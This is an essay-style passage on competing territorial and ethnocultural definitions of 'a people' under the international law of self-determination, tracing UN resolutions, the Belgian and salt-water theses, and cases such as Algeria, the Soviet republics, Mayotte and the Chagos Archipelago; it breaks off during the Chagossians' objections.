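# Territorial and ethnocultural definitions of "a people" in international law

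## The right of peoples to self-determination and its undefined holder

In international law, self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status, whether by forming a state, joining one, or governing itself within one. Colonies relied on it to become independent after the Second World War, and secessionist movements, indigenous peoples and governments still invoke it. The treaties and declarations that set out the right give it to "all peoples", but none of them defines a people, and there are two competing definitions. Under the territorial definition, a people is the whole population of a defined territory, above all a colony or an existing state, whatever its ethnic make-up. Under the ethnocultural definition, a people is a group whose members share a culture, language, religion or descent and usually think of themselves as one group, regardless of state borders.

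The territorial and ethnocultural definitions can divide the same population into very different peoples. In a hypothetical colony, three ethnic groups of a million people each live on the coast, in the hills and on the northern plain. Another half a million members of the northern group live across the border in a neighbouring state. Under the territorial definition, the colony's three million inhabitants are one people, and the northerners across the border belong to a different people, along with everyone else in that state. Under the ethnocultural definition, the colony is home to three peoples, and the northern people has one and a half million members, a third of whom live across the border.

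Suppose the colony votes on independence. The coast and the hills want it, but the north would rather join its kin in the neighboring country. If the colony is one people, the two million in favor outvote the north, which becomes part of the new state. If it is three peoples, the northerners have a claim to decide for themselves, and half a million people who cannot vote have a stake in that decision. A referendum cannot settle how many peoples there are, because somebody has to define the electorate before anyone votes (philosophers call this the boundary problem). An AI instructed to respect the decisions of peoples would also need a definition of "a people".

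Barten (2015) points out in *What's In a Name* that virtually all African states are multinational and that the colonies before them were too.

### What the texts contain

The United Nations Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination twice. Article 1(2) lists among the organisation's purposes friendly relations among nations based on "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55, on economic and social cooperation, repeats the phrase. Neither article grants anything to anyone in particular. Kilian (2019), in *Self-Determination of Peoples in the Charter of the United Nations*, infers from this placement that the founding states wrote down a principle and left later treaties and custom to turn it into rights. The French text contains the word "right" where the English does not, but Kilian thinks the difference changes nothing, given how little the drafters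 had agreed on. Ordinary usage does not settle what a "people" is either, since in the dictionaries Kilian consulted the word could mean a state, a nation, a body of voters, a race or an ethnic group.

Article 73 comes closer to identifying a holder, although it concerns self-government and never mentions self-determination. It opens Chapter XI of the Charter, which covers non-self-governing territories, in practice colonies. The states that administer them accept a duty to develop self-government according to the circumstances "of each territory and its peoples". This wording allows one territory to have several peoples, but the plural is weak evidence that the drafters intended this. Article 83, on strategic territories under UN trusteeship, uses the singular in "the people of each strategic area", and the drafters probably attached no theory to either choice.

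The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (Resolution 1514, 1960) turned the principle of self-determination into a right. Under paragraph 2, "all peoples have the right to self-determination", which entitles them to freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. Paragraph 5 requires the colonial powers to transfer all powers to "the peoples of those territories". This plural is more ambiguous than the one in Article 73, because it could also refer to many territories with one people each.

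Other parts of the resolution suggest a territorial definition. Paragraph 4 demands respect for the integrity of dependent peoples' "national territory", and paragraph 6 condemns any attempt to disrupt the national unity and territorial integrity "of a country". Both paragraphs reflect the principle of territorial integrity, which protects the territory of a state or a colony against division. A people whose national territory may not be divided sounds more like the population of a colony than like the northerners in the example, who live on both sides of a border. The Assembly dealt with which territories counted as colonies in a companion text, Resolution 1541.

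In 1966 the right entered two United Nations treaties, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) and its twin on economic, social and cultural rights. Their identical Article 1 repeats paragraph 2 of Resolution 1514 almost word for word. It adds that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth and that no one may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence. Its third paragraph obliges all states that join to promote self-determination, "including those having responsibility for" colonies. If the drafters had meant the right only for colonial peoples, they would have had little reason to put the duty on them all and then mention the colonial powers as a special case.

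Both covenants came into force in 1976, and some governments, including the American and British, dated the legal right to self-determination from then. But in 2019 the International Court of Justice held that self-determination had, since at least 1965, been part of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding (Ouellet, 2024, *Decolonisation and Self-Determination à géométrie variable*).

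The territorial definition has its best textual support in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), or Resolution 2625. It also begins with "all peoples". A people can exercise the right by forming an independent state, by freely associating or integrating with an existing state, or by adopting any other political status it freely chooses. The Declaration then switches to the singular. A colony's territory keeps a status "separate and distinct" from that of the administering power until "the people of the colony" have exercised their right. Another clause protects the territorial integrity of independent states whose government represents "the whole people belonging to the territory", without distinction of race, creed or colour.

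By 1970 the General Assembly was writing as if each colony and each state had one people, but its wording was not perfectly consistent. The 1970 declaration's section on non-intervention forbids the use of force to deprive peoples of their "national identity", which suggests that a people shares more than a territory, although the population of a state can have a national identity too.

### Why states left the word open

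The record of the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states negotiated the Charter, shows that they noticed the problem. The first draft did not mention self-determination, which was added at the Soviet Union's insistence. *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values* (Spijkers, 2011) describes the debate that followed, in which Belgium objected that the amendment confused peoples with states. Belgium argued that "peoples" in the expression "the peoples' right of self-determination" meant national groups that do not identify with the population of a state. It warned that if groups defined in this ethnocultural way held the right, promoting it might invite interference inside states and do nothing for friendly relations between them. The conference rejected Belgium's alternative wording and kept the Soviet one.

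Some delegates would accept the principle only if it meant self-government and not secession. Near the end of the conference, a member of the committee that coordinated the text still wondered whether the principle meant a state's right to its own democratic institutions or a right of secession for all peoples. The committee suggested that the drafters clarify the point, but they never did. According to the international lawyer Antonio Cassese, whose account Kilian follows, the delegates agreed only that Article 1(2) did not include secession by minorities, independence for colonies, or a population's right to choose its rulers in regular free elections.

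The same gap reappeared when the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, worked on the covenants. According to the summary record of those debates, the UN General Assembly's *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955), one speaker in October described self-determination as "a right of ethnic and cultural groups". A month later, according to the same record, another delegate objected that a legal instrument must define the right, describe its beneficiaries and identify who owes the obligations, and that the new draft of Article 1 did not. The final article describes the beneficiaries only as "all peoples".

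Kilian argues that self-determination entered international law because it was vague, which let states interpret the principle in the way that least harmed their interests. This seems broadly right. A government with colonies, a government with restless minorities and a government that wanted to end other countries' empires could all accept the same wording. The 1945 debates also contain much confusion, so calling the omission a strategy from the start would oversimplify. But states later had chances to define "a people" and did not take them, and some have found the lack of a definition useful. Barten cites cases in which governments refused a group its rights on the ground that the term was undefined.

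More than sixty years after the Charter, states still disagreed about who could hold the right to self-determination and what it allowed when the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in 2008 about Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. From the written submissions, Kilian lists seven states that denied Kosovo the right, including China, Serbia and to some extent the United Kingdom. Thirteen others, including Germany, Poland and Egypt, took the opposite view but disagreed among themselves on the details. Four more, Russia, Slovakia, Spain and Japan, conceded that it was doubtful whether the principle applied at all.

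### External and internal self-determination

Distinguishing between two claims that a people might make eases the dispute somewhat. External self-determination concerns a people's place among states, including independence or union with another state. Internal self-determination concerns how a people governs itself within a state. The clearest official statement of the distinction is *General Recommendation XXI* (1996) of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), the expert body that monitors the UN treaty on racial discrimination. The committee described the internal aspect as the right of all peoples to pursue their economic, social and cultural development without outside interference, and linked it to every citizen's right to take part in public affairs. Its main examples of the external aspect were the liberation of peoples from colonialism and the ban on subjecting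 them to foreign domination.

CERD added that international law has not recognised a general right of peoples to secede unilaterally from a state, though the parties remain free to agree on a separation. It also gave the practical reason that the break-up of states may harm human rights, peace and security.

Internal self-determination requires different things under the two definitions. If the people is the whole population, a representative government that doesn't discriminate largely satisfies it. If each ethnic group is a people, the northerners in the example could ask for their own parliament or schools even in a well-run democracy. CERD did not clearly choose between these readings. It called on governments to respect the rights of "all peoples within a State", in the plural, and in the next paragraph repeated the 1970 clause about "the whole people belonging to the territory". For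 ethnic groups within a state, it referred to their members' rights to live in dignity, preserve their culture, share fairly in national growth and play their part in government. It also asked governments to consider, where appropriate, giving members of ethnic or linguistic groups the right to engage in activities that help preserve their identity.

### Peoples and minorities

A group that does not count as a people may still be a minority, whose members have different legal rights. Article 27 of the civil and political rights covenant protects the right of persons belonging to ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together with other members of the group. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994) distinguishes these rights from self-determination, because people who sent complaints to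 the Committee had sometimes confused the two. Minority rights belong to individuals, who can claim them through the covenant's procedure for individual complaints, whereas self-determination belongs to peoples and cannot be claimed through that procedure. The Committee added that the enjoyment of minority rights does not prejudice a state's sovereignty or territorial integrity.

The northerners' rights therefore depend on whether they are classed as a people or a minority. As a people, they could claim a say over the political status of their land, while as a minority, each of them has a right to speak the northern language and keep northern customs in whatever state the majority creates.

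International law has no test for distinguishing a people from a minority. Francesco Capotorti, a UN special rapporteur, proposed the most widely accepted working definition of a minority in 1977. It describes a group smaller than the rest of the population and not dominant, whose members are nationals of the state, differ from the others in ethnicity, religion or language, and show some solidarity in preserving what sets them apart. (The Human Rights Committee dropped the nationality requirement, so even migrant workers and visitors can qualify.) Apart from the conditions about size and dominance, this is very close to the ethnocultural definition of a people. Barten reports that in 2005 a UN working group on minorities accepted that the same persons may claim minority rights as individuals and, when they act as a group, base claims on self-determination. Under the territorial definition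 the overlap mostly disappears, because a group inside a larger population is only part of a people.

### Three approaches in legal scholarship

Barten divides the scholarship into territorial and "characteristics" camps. Ouellet distinguishes three approaches, using terms from the international lawyer Olivier Corten. Under the territorial approach, each country has a single people, and the only other peoples with a claim to independence are those of colonies. Most adherents identify a colony by the sea between it and the state that rules it. Under the constitutive approach, a colonial people exists in law when the UN General Assembly lists its territory as non-self-governing. Under the national approach, which corresponds to the ethnocultural definition, a people is a community with a common culture or ethnicity and a collective will to remain distinct, so one state can contain several peoples.

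Ouellet argues that the national approach best explains the independence of the former Soviet republics, which Russia had mostly conquered overland and which the General Assembly never listed. He objects that the constitutive approach makes a people's existence depend on winning a majority in a political body, whatever the facts. In the invented colony, however, the constitutive approach lets the General Assembly pick the territory, and once it has, the inhabitants of the coast, the hills and the northern plain are one people, just as they are under the territorial approach.

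## Which territories count as colonies: the salt-water and Belgian theses

The territorial and constitutive approaches both require someone to determine which territories are colonies. The UN Charter doesn't list them or assign anyone to do so, but the list grew out of a reporting duty in the Charter. Article 73(e), in *Chapter XI* on non-self-governing territories, requires the administering powers to regularly send the Secretary-General statistics and other technical information on economic, social and educational conditions in each territory.

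The duty to report is limited, because governments may withhold information for security or constitutional reasons. But a government that reported on a territory was treating it as covered by Chapter XI. It also exposed the territory to scrutiny by a UN committee of sixteen states, half of which had no colonies, according to *Defending Empire at the United Nations*, a history of these disputes. Reporting mattered more after December 1952, when the General Assembly recommended in Resolution 637 that the administering powers promote self-determination for the peoples of these territories. From then on, being listed helped a population to count as a people.

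### The first list

The colonial powers themselves supplied the first list. The UN General Assembly's *Transmission of Information under Article 73e of the Charter* (1946), or Resolution 66, lists the territories that governments had reported on or meant to report on. Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States together named 74 territories.

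Because each government chose which territories to name, the list had odd gaps. France named Morocco and Tunisia but left out Algeria, which lies between them and which it governed as part of France. The United States named Alaska and Hawaii but no Native American nation. The Soviet Union named no territories, and Portugal and Spain did not join the UN until 1955. Ouellet also sees no apparent reason for including Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland where only settlers lived. Nearly all the territories lay overseas from the state that ruled them. Alaska was a partial exception, because Canada separates it from the rest of the United States.

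Governments could also stop reporting. By October 1953 they had done so for fifteen of the 74 territories, Poland's delegate complained in the Fourth Committee, which handled colonial questions (minutes in UN General Assembly, *Factors which should be taken into account in deciding whether a territory*). The Assembly had worried about this since 1949 and had asked several committees to list "factors" for deciding whether a territory had attained self-government. Most colonial powers replied that only the ruling state could decide, while most other members thought the Assembly could. Belgium introduced its thesis during this dispute.

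### The Belgian thesis

Fernand van Langenhove, Belgium's ambassador to the UN, published a book on the thesis in 1954. He complained that the UN criticised the treatment of dependent peoples in colonies while sparing independent countries the same scrutiny. Pierre Ryckmans, a governor of the Belgian Congo who later represented Belgium on the UN's Trusteeship Council, and Joseph Nisot, its acting representative to the General Assembly, argued along the same lines. The most compact statement is the reservation that Belgium entered in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Factors (Non-Self-Governing Territories)* (1953). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

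1. Chapter XI covers "territories whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government". The phrase is general. It does not mention colonies and makes no exception for land inside independent states.
2. Peoples who do not govern themselves live inside many independent states as well as in colonies.
3. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had bound its members to treat justly the native inhabitants of territories under their control. Nisot argued that a narrow reading of Chapter XI took this guarantee away from a large part of them.
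4. If the Assembly's factors can show that a territory has become self-governing, they can also show that one has not. A state that applies them to other states' territories cannot refuse to apply them to its own.
5. The duties of Chapter XI, including the reports, therefore bind every state with such a people inside its borders, and not only the eight that had been reporting.

The peoples in this argument are ethnocultural groups, as they were in Belgium's objection at San Francisco in 1945. Belgium feared interference inside states at that time, but by 1953 it seemed to favor some interference of this kind.

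The Belgian thesis only seemed to widen the reach of Chapter XI, because the same reservation made each state the sole judge of whether the chapter applied to its territories. The General Assembly could offer only non-binding opinions. Taken as a whole, the Belgian position would have extended the duties to many more states but left the UN unable to enforce them against any.

British officials made a related complaint. In 1957 Sir Alan Burns, who had represented Britain on the Trusteeship Council, attacked what he called the "Salt Water Fallacy", citing a 1947 speech by Sir Hilton Poynton. The fallacy was to approve of a country expanding over land and absorbing other peoples, but to call the same expansion imperialism when it happened across the sea. Burns gave the Soviet Union as an example. He also accused the United States and Latin American countries of "internal colonialism" towards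 their indigenous populations.

Poynton argued that since everyone recognised Soviet sovereignty over a vast area that Russia had taken overland, everyone should also accept the British Empire as a single unit. His argument would have released the territories already under international scrutiny, whereas Belgium's would have added more, which was Belgium's stated aim. The comparison between land and sea empires supports both conclusions equally well, which may be why colonial governments liked it.

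### The replies, and the Congo

Few delegates who answered Belgium in October 1953 engaged with its argument at length. According to the minutes of 5 October (UN General Assembly, *Factors which should be taken into account in deciding whether a territory*, 1953), Syria's delegate could hardly believe that Belgium wished to apply Chapter XI to sovereign UN members, and thought this "would be stretching logic too far". Bolivia, which has a large indigenous population, said it would never let anyone regard it as a colony. Its delegate also thought Belgium contradicted itself in its reservation by making each state the judge of its own obligations while asserting that many states had obligations they did not admit. The two claims are compatible, because a state can owe a duty and also be the only one entitled to say so, although such a duty has little value.

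Denmark accepted part of the argument. Its delegate told the committee that the factors applied to deciding whether to start reporting as well as whether to stop, and that all members should examine their own position. In the same speech, he announced that Denmark would stop reporting on Greenland, which had become part of the Danish state.

Uruguay and Israel had a better reply, based on Article 74 of the United Nations Charter. Under that article, states promise to be good neighbours in their policy towards the territories covered by Chapter XI, "no less than in respect of their metropolitan areas", meaning the home territories of states that have colonies. The delegates argued that because the article treats the two as different, Chapter XI cannot apply to a state's home territory.

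This shows that the drafters had a distinction in mind, but not which territories fall on each side of it. Belgium could answer that the forest home of an Amazonian people is no more "metropolitan" than the Congo. If a state's own description settled the matter, France could have exempted Algeria by calling it French, which the anti-colonial states would never have accepted. Israel's delegate saw the difficulty and asked whether it would be wise to start discussing what a metropolitan territory was.

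Egypt mainly disputed the claim that each state judges for itself. Its delegate said that a state accepts limits on its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, so the Charter's ban on UN intervention in domestic affairs cannot cover matters that the Charter itself regulates. This answers that part of the reservation well, but it also helps the rest of the thesis, because if Chapter XI does cover peoples inside independent states, those states cannot plead domestic jurisdiction either.

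*Defending Empire at the United Nations* describes the Belgian thesis as "undoubtedly connected" to the Belgian government's wish to shield human rights abuses in its African colonies from criticism, but calls the point about indigenous populations in independent countries important. Belgium's conduct fits this account of its motives. It refused to take part in the committee that examined colonial reports, and its reservation would have made it the sole judge of the Congo's status.

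Belgium's motive is a reason to doubt its sincerity, but it doesn't affect what Chapter XI covers. Under the wording, an indigenous people in Brazil or Siberia would have had the same claim if a state without colonies had made the argument. Belgium also kept making the argument after the Congo became independent in June 1960. Ouellet reports that in December its delegate told the Assembly that it should condemn colonialism everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, and could not apply a double standard. By then Belgium had no more reports on the Congo to avoid, though the speech could have come from resentment as easily as from conviction.

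Belgium seems to have been right that the words of Chapter XI were broad enough to cover peoples inside states, but wrong about what the drafters intended. No government in 1946, including Belgium's, named a people within its home territory. The Belgian reading also had a practical problem. In the 1953 committee, the British delegate said in a different context that several "peoples" with conflicting wishes might live in one territory, and that nobody had ever found an acceptable definition of the word, according to the UN General Assembly's report. A duty owed to every people inside every state would have made a definition urgent, and the Assembly was in no position to supply one.

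### From "land, sea or other natural obstacles" to Resolution 1541

The Assembly's criteria changed over the 1950s, and the change bears on whether only overseas territories can be colonies. In January 1952 the UN General Assembly (1952) attached a first list of factors to Resolution 567. One was how far a territory's geographical position affected its relations with the capital, for instance through "separation by land, sea or other natural obstacles". Another was whether the territory's population differed in race, language, religion, heritage or aspirations from the peoples of the country it was joining.

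Both factors appeared in the part of the list that covered territories freely associated, on equal terms, with the ruling country or another one. They were meant to help the Assembly judge whether such a union was genuine. If an ocean or a mountain range separated a population from the capital, and that population had little in common with the people there, the Assembly had reason to scrutinize a claim that the two had become one country. Nobody had yet used these factors to define a colony.

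In December 1952, the UN General Assembly provisionally approved a revised list of factors in Resolution 648. A year later it adopted Resolution 742, *Factors which should be taken into account in deciding whether a Territory* (1953), by 32 votes to 19. The new resolution kept the phrase about land, sea and natural obstacles and added the interests of neighbouring states, as the text on the Hawaiian Independence Home Page shows.

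The final version is the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960), or Resolution 1541, which the Assembly adopted one day after the declaration on colonial independence. Its Principle I contains an answer to the Belgian thesis. According to this principle, the authors of the Charter had in mind territories "then known to be of the colonial type". Principles IV and V then provide a test, which has three steps:

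1. Is the territory "geographically separate" from the country that administers it?
2. Is it "distinct ethnically and/or culturally" from that country? A territory that meets both conditions is presumptively non-self-governing, and the administering power should report on it.
3. Do administrative, political, legal, economic or historical factors arbitrarily place the territory in a subordinate position? If so, they support the presumption.

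The test therefore contains an ethnocultural element, although lawyers usually treat it as the foundation of the territorial definition. Portugal, saying that it opposed all discrimination based on race or colour, objected to that element in the Fourth Committee. But the test compares the territory only with the country that rules it. In the invented colony, the coast, the hills and the north have to differ from the administering power but need not resemble one another. Ethnicity helped to put a territory on the list, but the Assembly then generally treated everyone in the territory as one people, regardless of ethnicity.

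The text of the test does not mention the sea. The salt-water thesis, that a territory counts as a colony only if sea separates it from the state that rules it, is an interpretation of "geographically separate", and Ouellet thinks it is mistaken. The committee that drafted the principles used Resolutions 648 and 742 as background, which were about two and a half times as long as the new text. Ouellet finds no sign that the committee meant to change the substance of those resolutions, and so reads "geographically separate" as shorthand for separation by land, sea or other natural obstacles.

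The debate on the draft supports this to some extent, since nobody in Ouellet's account proposed that the word meant the sea alone. Spain mocked the criterion by asking whether a strait was enough or an ocean was needed. The Philippines wondered how it applied to states made up of islands. Liberia thought the concept was self-explanatory, and Somalia reserved the right to argue for a wider application.

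But the older phrase gives Ouellet only limited support. It came from a list of reasons to doubt a union with the ruling country, and "separation by land" most naturally describes two places with other land between them, such as Alaska and the rest of the United States, rather than two that share a border. The phrase shows that the separation need not be by sea, but not that a neighbouring province can be "geographically separate".

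### Algeria and the Portuguese provinces

Algeria passes the test easily. The Mediterranean separates it from France, and most of its people were Arab or Berber Muslims. It was also subordinate, since a 1947 statute gave the electoral college dominated by under a million settlers as many seats in the local assembly as the college for some eight million Muslims. France nevertheless never reported on Algeria, and the Assembly never listed it. Instead, at its 1960 session, the Assembly adopted a resolution recognising the Algerian people's right to self-determination and independence. The United Nations' repertory of practice notes that this resolution expressly invoked Article 1(2) of the Charter.

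Algeria is a problem for the constitutive approach because the Assembly recognised a colonial people there without putting the territory on the list. The list therefore cannot be the only thing that establishes a colonial people. A defender could reply that any recognition by the Assembly is enough, but then the approach has little to do with Chapter XI.

Portugal tried the French argument on a larger scale, calling its colonies "overseas provinces" of a single Portuguese state and reporting on none of them. In Resolution 1542, adopted on the same day as the twelve principles, the Assembly listed the territories itself, including Angola, Mozambique, Portuguese Guinea, Goa and Timor. It thereby rejected the claim that only the ruling state could say what was a colony. Oceans separated most of the territories from Portugal, their populations differed from Portugal's, and a government in Lisbon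 controlled them. Senegal's delegate called their provincial status a "legal fiction". Spain avoided a similar listing by agreeing to provide information.

Some delegations wanted to include Spain's Canary Islands, which lie off the African coast, but no resolution mentioned them. The islands are geographically separate from Spain, but Ouellet doubts that their people, who are mostly descended from settlers, are ethnically or culturally distinct from Spaniards. If Ouellet is right, the Canaries show that separation by sea alone was not enough for a territory to count as a colony.

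### The Soviet republics

The hardest case is the Soviet Union's non-Russian republics, which became independent in 1991. Ouellet applies each criterion to them in turn. The peoples of Central Asia were mostly Muslim and spoke Turkic or Iranic languages, while Ukraine, Georgia and Armenia had their own national cultures. Russia had conquered most of these lands or turned protection agreements into annexations. It took what is now Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan between about 1730 and 1895, when Britain and France were also acquiring colonies in Asia.

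There is substantial evidence that the Soviet republics were subordinate to Moscow. Moscow controlled them through a centralised Communist Party in which Russians held the most important posts. Internal passports recorded each citizen's nationality and limited the movement of several groups. So many settlers arrived in Kazakhstan that Kazakhs made up only about 40% of its population in 1989. Central Asia supplied food and raw materials such as cotton, and imported manufactured goods. In 1990, income per head was 47% of the Soviet average in Tajikistan and 52% in Uzbekistan, compared with about 115% in Russia.

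Economic exploitation is harder to see elsewhere. Ukraine was slightly above the Soviet average, and the Baltic peoples were more industrialised and better educated than the Russians. Ouellet replies that conquest, assimilation and the lack of political control are enough, because the people of a relatively well-off dependency can be just as subject to foreign rule. This is consistent with Principle V, which lists economic factors as only one of several kinds of factor.

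Ouellet also shows that many governments saw the resemblance at the time. About 20 of the UN's 99 members said during the 1960 debates that the resolutions covered Soviet colonialism or that there should be no double standard. The United States called the USSR the largest colonial empire in the world. These speeches had obvious Cold War motives, and Spain, Portugal and South Africa, which joined in, had obvious motives of their own. But Ireland, Malaya and Congo-Brazzaville, which had all been under foreign rule, also asked for decolonisation to apply everywhere. The Republic of China, which still held China's seat, said that "a colony is a colony", whether a state had expanded overland or overseas.

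The Soviet Union answered that the criticism interfered in its internal affairs. The same defence had failed for Portugal, and Ouellet argues convincingly that it worked for the Soviet Union because of votes in the Assembly. Resolution 1541 would have allowed the republics to integrate with Russia as equals, but only after a free and informed vote by universal suffrage (Principle IX), which they had never held. The Soviet constitution gave them a right to secede, but according to the Republic of China's delegate, any attempt to use it was a serious crime.

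Ouellet's case is weakest on geography. To show separation, Ouellet relies on the older phrase about land and natural obstacles, citing mountain chains and the desert of Turkestan. That might work for Tajikistan, or for Georgia behind the Caucasus, but it works badly for Ukraine, which has no such barrier with Russia, and for northern Kazakhstan, where the steppe continues across the border. If every border between a ruling people and a conquered one counts as separation, the word "separate" in Principle IV adds nothing to "distinct".

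There are two further objections. First, Principle I confines Chapter XI to territories "then known to be of the colonial type", and in 1945 states did not treat the Soviet republics as colonies. Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus) had their own seats in the UN, although they had little independence in foreign policy. Second, 20 states said that the resolutions applied to the USSR, but about 80 did not, and the Assembly never acted on the suggestion. By Ouellet's own account, Alaska and Namibia are the only exceptions to a practice of listing overseas colonies. Namibia was a special case because South Africa had received it as a League of Nations mandate.

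There was also a policy reason to exclude contiguous land. Most states contain some group whose territory an earlier government took by force, and the new states of Africa and Asia would have faced claims from such groups almost at once. Requiring geographic separation gave the Assembly a limit it could apply without investigating the history of every province. The limit was still unfair, because it spared the continental empires for a reason that meant nothing to the people living under them. Excluding most Soviet republics is defensible as a reading of Resolution 1541 but not as an account of who lived under colonial rule, and Ouellet's evidence on Central Asia in particular is hard to rebut. When the republics became independent, they kept the administrative borders that Moscow had drawn.

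### Tibet and the Native American nations

Tibet has a stronger claim to geographical separation than Ukraine, since high mountains and plateaus cut it off from most of China, but it too shares a long land border with the Chinese provinces. Tibet's language, religion and institutions made it distinct. Chinese troops entered in 1950, and China suppressed a revolt there in 1959. Ireland and Italy raised Tibet in the 1960 debates.

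A literal reading of Principle I would exclude Tibet, which governed itself in 1945 and so was nobody's colony. On that reading, a state could escape Chapter XI by conquering a territory late enough. Listing Tibet was also difficult in practice, because the Beijing government did not sit in the UN until 1971 and the rival Chinese government that held the seat until then claimed Tibet too. The General Assembly never listed the territory, but in a 1961 resolution it referred to the Tibetan people's right to self-determination. The Chinese communists had gone further in 1931, when, Ouellet notes, the constitution of their small Soviet republic gave Tibetans and Mongolians full self-determination, including a choice between joining China and forming their own state. The party changed its position after 1937.

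Native American nations meet two parts of the test, because they are culturally distinct from the majority and the United States conquered them and placed them under its laws. They fail the third because a reservation in Arizona or South Dakota is surrounded by US territory, so it is not geographically separate on any of the readings that delegates discussed. Principle IV therefore excludes them, although they are the kind of peoples Burns had in mind when he wrote of internal colonialism. Indigenous peoples instead gained international recognition of a right to self-determination through the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

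Alaska's indigenous peoples did live in a listed territory, but the listing helped them little. Settlers outnumbered them from around 1940. When Alaska voted on its future, voters could choose to become an American state or remain an American territory, but they could not choose independence. Ouellet adds that the census had undercounted the indigenous population and that not all of them had a chance to vote. Alaska became a state in 1959, and the General Assembly removed it from the list that December.

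## One territory, one people: how the United Nations applied the rule

The General Assembly treated the inhabitants of a colony as one people and usually opposed dividing the territory before independence. Belize (2018) set out this rule precisely in a written statement to the International Court of Justice. It said that the right to self-determination belongs to the people of "a single territorial unit", that the unit must stay whole until they exercise the right, and that the administering power must not prevent them from deciding the future of all of it. Belize had an interest in the rule because it is a former colony and Guatemala claims roughly half of its land.

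The rule rests mainly on paragraph 6 of Resolution 1514, which protects the territorial integrity "of a country". The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, mostly from states with colonies. But Summers points out in *Decolonisation Revisited and the Obligation not to divide a Non-Self-Governing Territory* that the resolution never defined "country" and that states understood the word in conflicting ways. If the country is the colony, paragraph 6 forbids the administering power to keep part of it. If the country is a state that lost the territory to a colonial power long ago, paragraph 6 favours giving the territory back, whatever its inhabitants want. The Comoros and Mauritius relied on the first reading, while Spain uses the second to claim Gibraltar and Argentina uses it to claim the Falkland Islands.

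### Mayotte and the other Comoros

The Comoros are four islands between Mozambique and Madagascar. France acquired Mayotte in the 1840s, decades before the other three, and later governed all four as one territory. On 13 December 1974, nine days before the islanders voted on independence, the General Assembly affirmed the unity and territorial integrity of the whole archipelago in Resolution 3291.

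About 95% of voters in the Comoros chose independence, but on Mayotte more than 63% voted against it, and nearly all the "no" votes in the archipelago came from there. French law left some doubt about whether the result should be counted for the whole archipelago or island by island, because the statute that called the vote referred to the "populations" of the Comoros, in the plural. In mid-1975 the French parliament decided that each island would have to approve a new constitution separately. The Comorian chamber of deputies responded on 6 July by declaring all four islands independent.

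The UN admitted the new state in November 1975, and the Assembly's resolution named Mayotte as one of the state's islands. France stayed on Mayotte anyway. On 6 February 1976 it vetoed a Security Council resolution on the dispute, and two days later it held a vote on the island, in which 99.4% of voters chose to remain with France. In October the Assembly declared this vote and a second one in April null and void, by 102 votes to 1 with 28 abstentions (Resolution 31/4). It repeated its position in resolutions until 1994. Mayotte has been a French department since 2011.

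The ethnocultural definition might not have produced a different result. Most people on Mayotte are Sunni Muslims, like those on the other islands, and speak a closely related language, although a large minority speak a Malagasy language. Their quarrel with the other islands was mainly political. They feared domination by Grande Comore and Anjouan, and resented the transfer of the capital from Mayotte to Grande Comore. Mayotte differed from the other islands mostly in what its people wanted, and neither definition treats that as enough to make them a separate people.

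The Assembly had a good reason to refuse a separate count. If an administering power may recount the votes by district after losing, it can keep every district where it is popular or has a naval base. This argument is strong against France's conduct in 1975 but weaker against the islanders, who had opposed independence in the original vote and kept voting for France long after the timing could explain their choice.

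### The Chagos Archipelago

Britain detached the Chagos islands from its colony of Mauritius in November 1965 to make room for an American military base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius became independent a little over two years later. The islands are about 2,200 km from Mauritius. According to Summers, 1,500 to 1,800 people lived there, in a community that dated from the early nineteenth century. Britain had removed all of them by 1973, mostly to Mauritius, where many lived in severe poverty.

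When the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the detachment, Britain and Mauritius disagreed about what a colony is. Britain's submissions, as Summers describes them, partly treated a colony as lands and people that a government had placed under one authority. On this view, moving some islands from one administrative centre to another was not unusual, and Mauritian ministers had agreed to it in 1965. Mauritius argued that Britain had dismembered a people, and that ministers under colonial rule could not consent on that people's behalf.

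Britain and the United States argued that the relevant custom became binding only around 1970, with the declaration on friendly relations, which would have been too late to protect Mauritius. Mauritius and its supporters dated it to Resolution 1514 in 1960 or earlier.

The Court agreed with Mauritius in its advisory opinion of 25 February 2019. It tied the right to self-determination to "the entirety of a non-self-governing territory", so an administering power may detach a part only if the people of the territory freely and genuinely want this. The Court did not accept the 1965 agreement as proof that the people wanted the detachment, because one party to it was under the authority of the other. It found by thirteen votes to one that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2019 by 116 votes to 6.

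In this opinion, the people is the population of Mauritius, and the Chagossians are a tiny part of it. Mauritius had about three quarters of a million inhabitants in 1965. In a vote of the whole colony on the future of the Chagos Islands, the islanders would have cast fewer than one vote in 400. The Assembly had already assumed that the Chagossians were part of the Mauritian people when it asked the Court about resettling Mauritius's "nationals, in particular those of Chagossian origin". The Court treated their resettlement as a human rights question for the Assembly to handle while completing the decolonisation of Mauritius.

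#### The Chagossians' objections

Many Chagossians reject this, and Rule, Denniston and DeVincenzi (2026) set out their case in *Chagossians, the Chagos Islands, and the right to self-determination*. The article is partisan, because Philip Rule is lead counsel for Chagossians who are suing the British authorities, but it quotes much useful evidence. English judges have recognised the islanders as a distinct group, and in 2000 Lord Justice Laws called them "an indigenous people". Rule, Denniston and DeVincenzi object that the International Court dealt with one state's complaint against another and never considered the Chagossians' rights as Chagossians. Nobody has asked the Chagossians to consent to Mauritian rule, and most appear to have chosen British over Mauritian citizenship since British citizenship became available to them in 2002.

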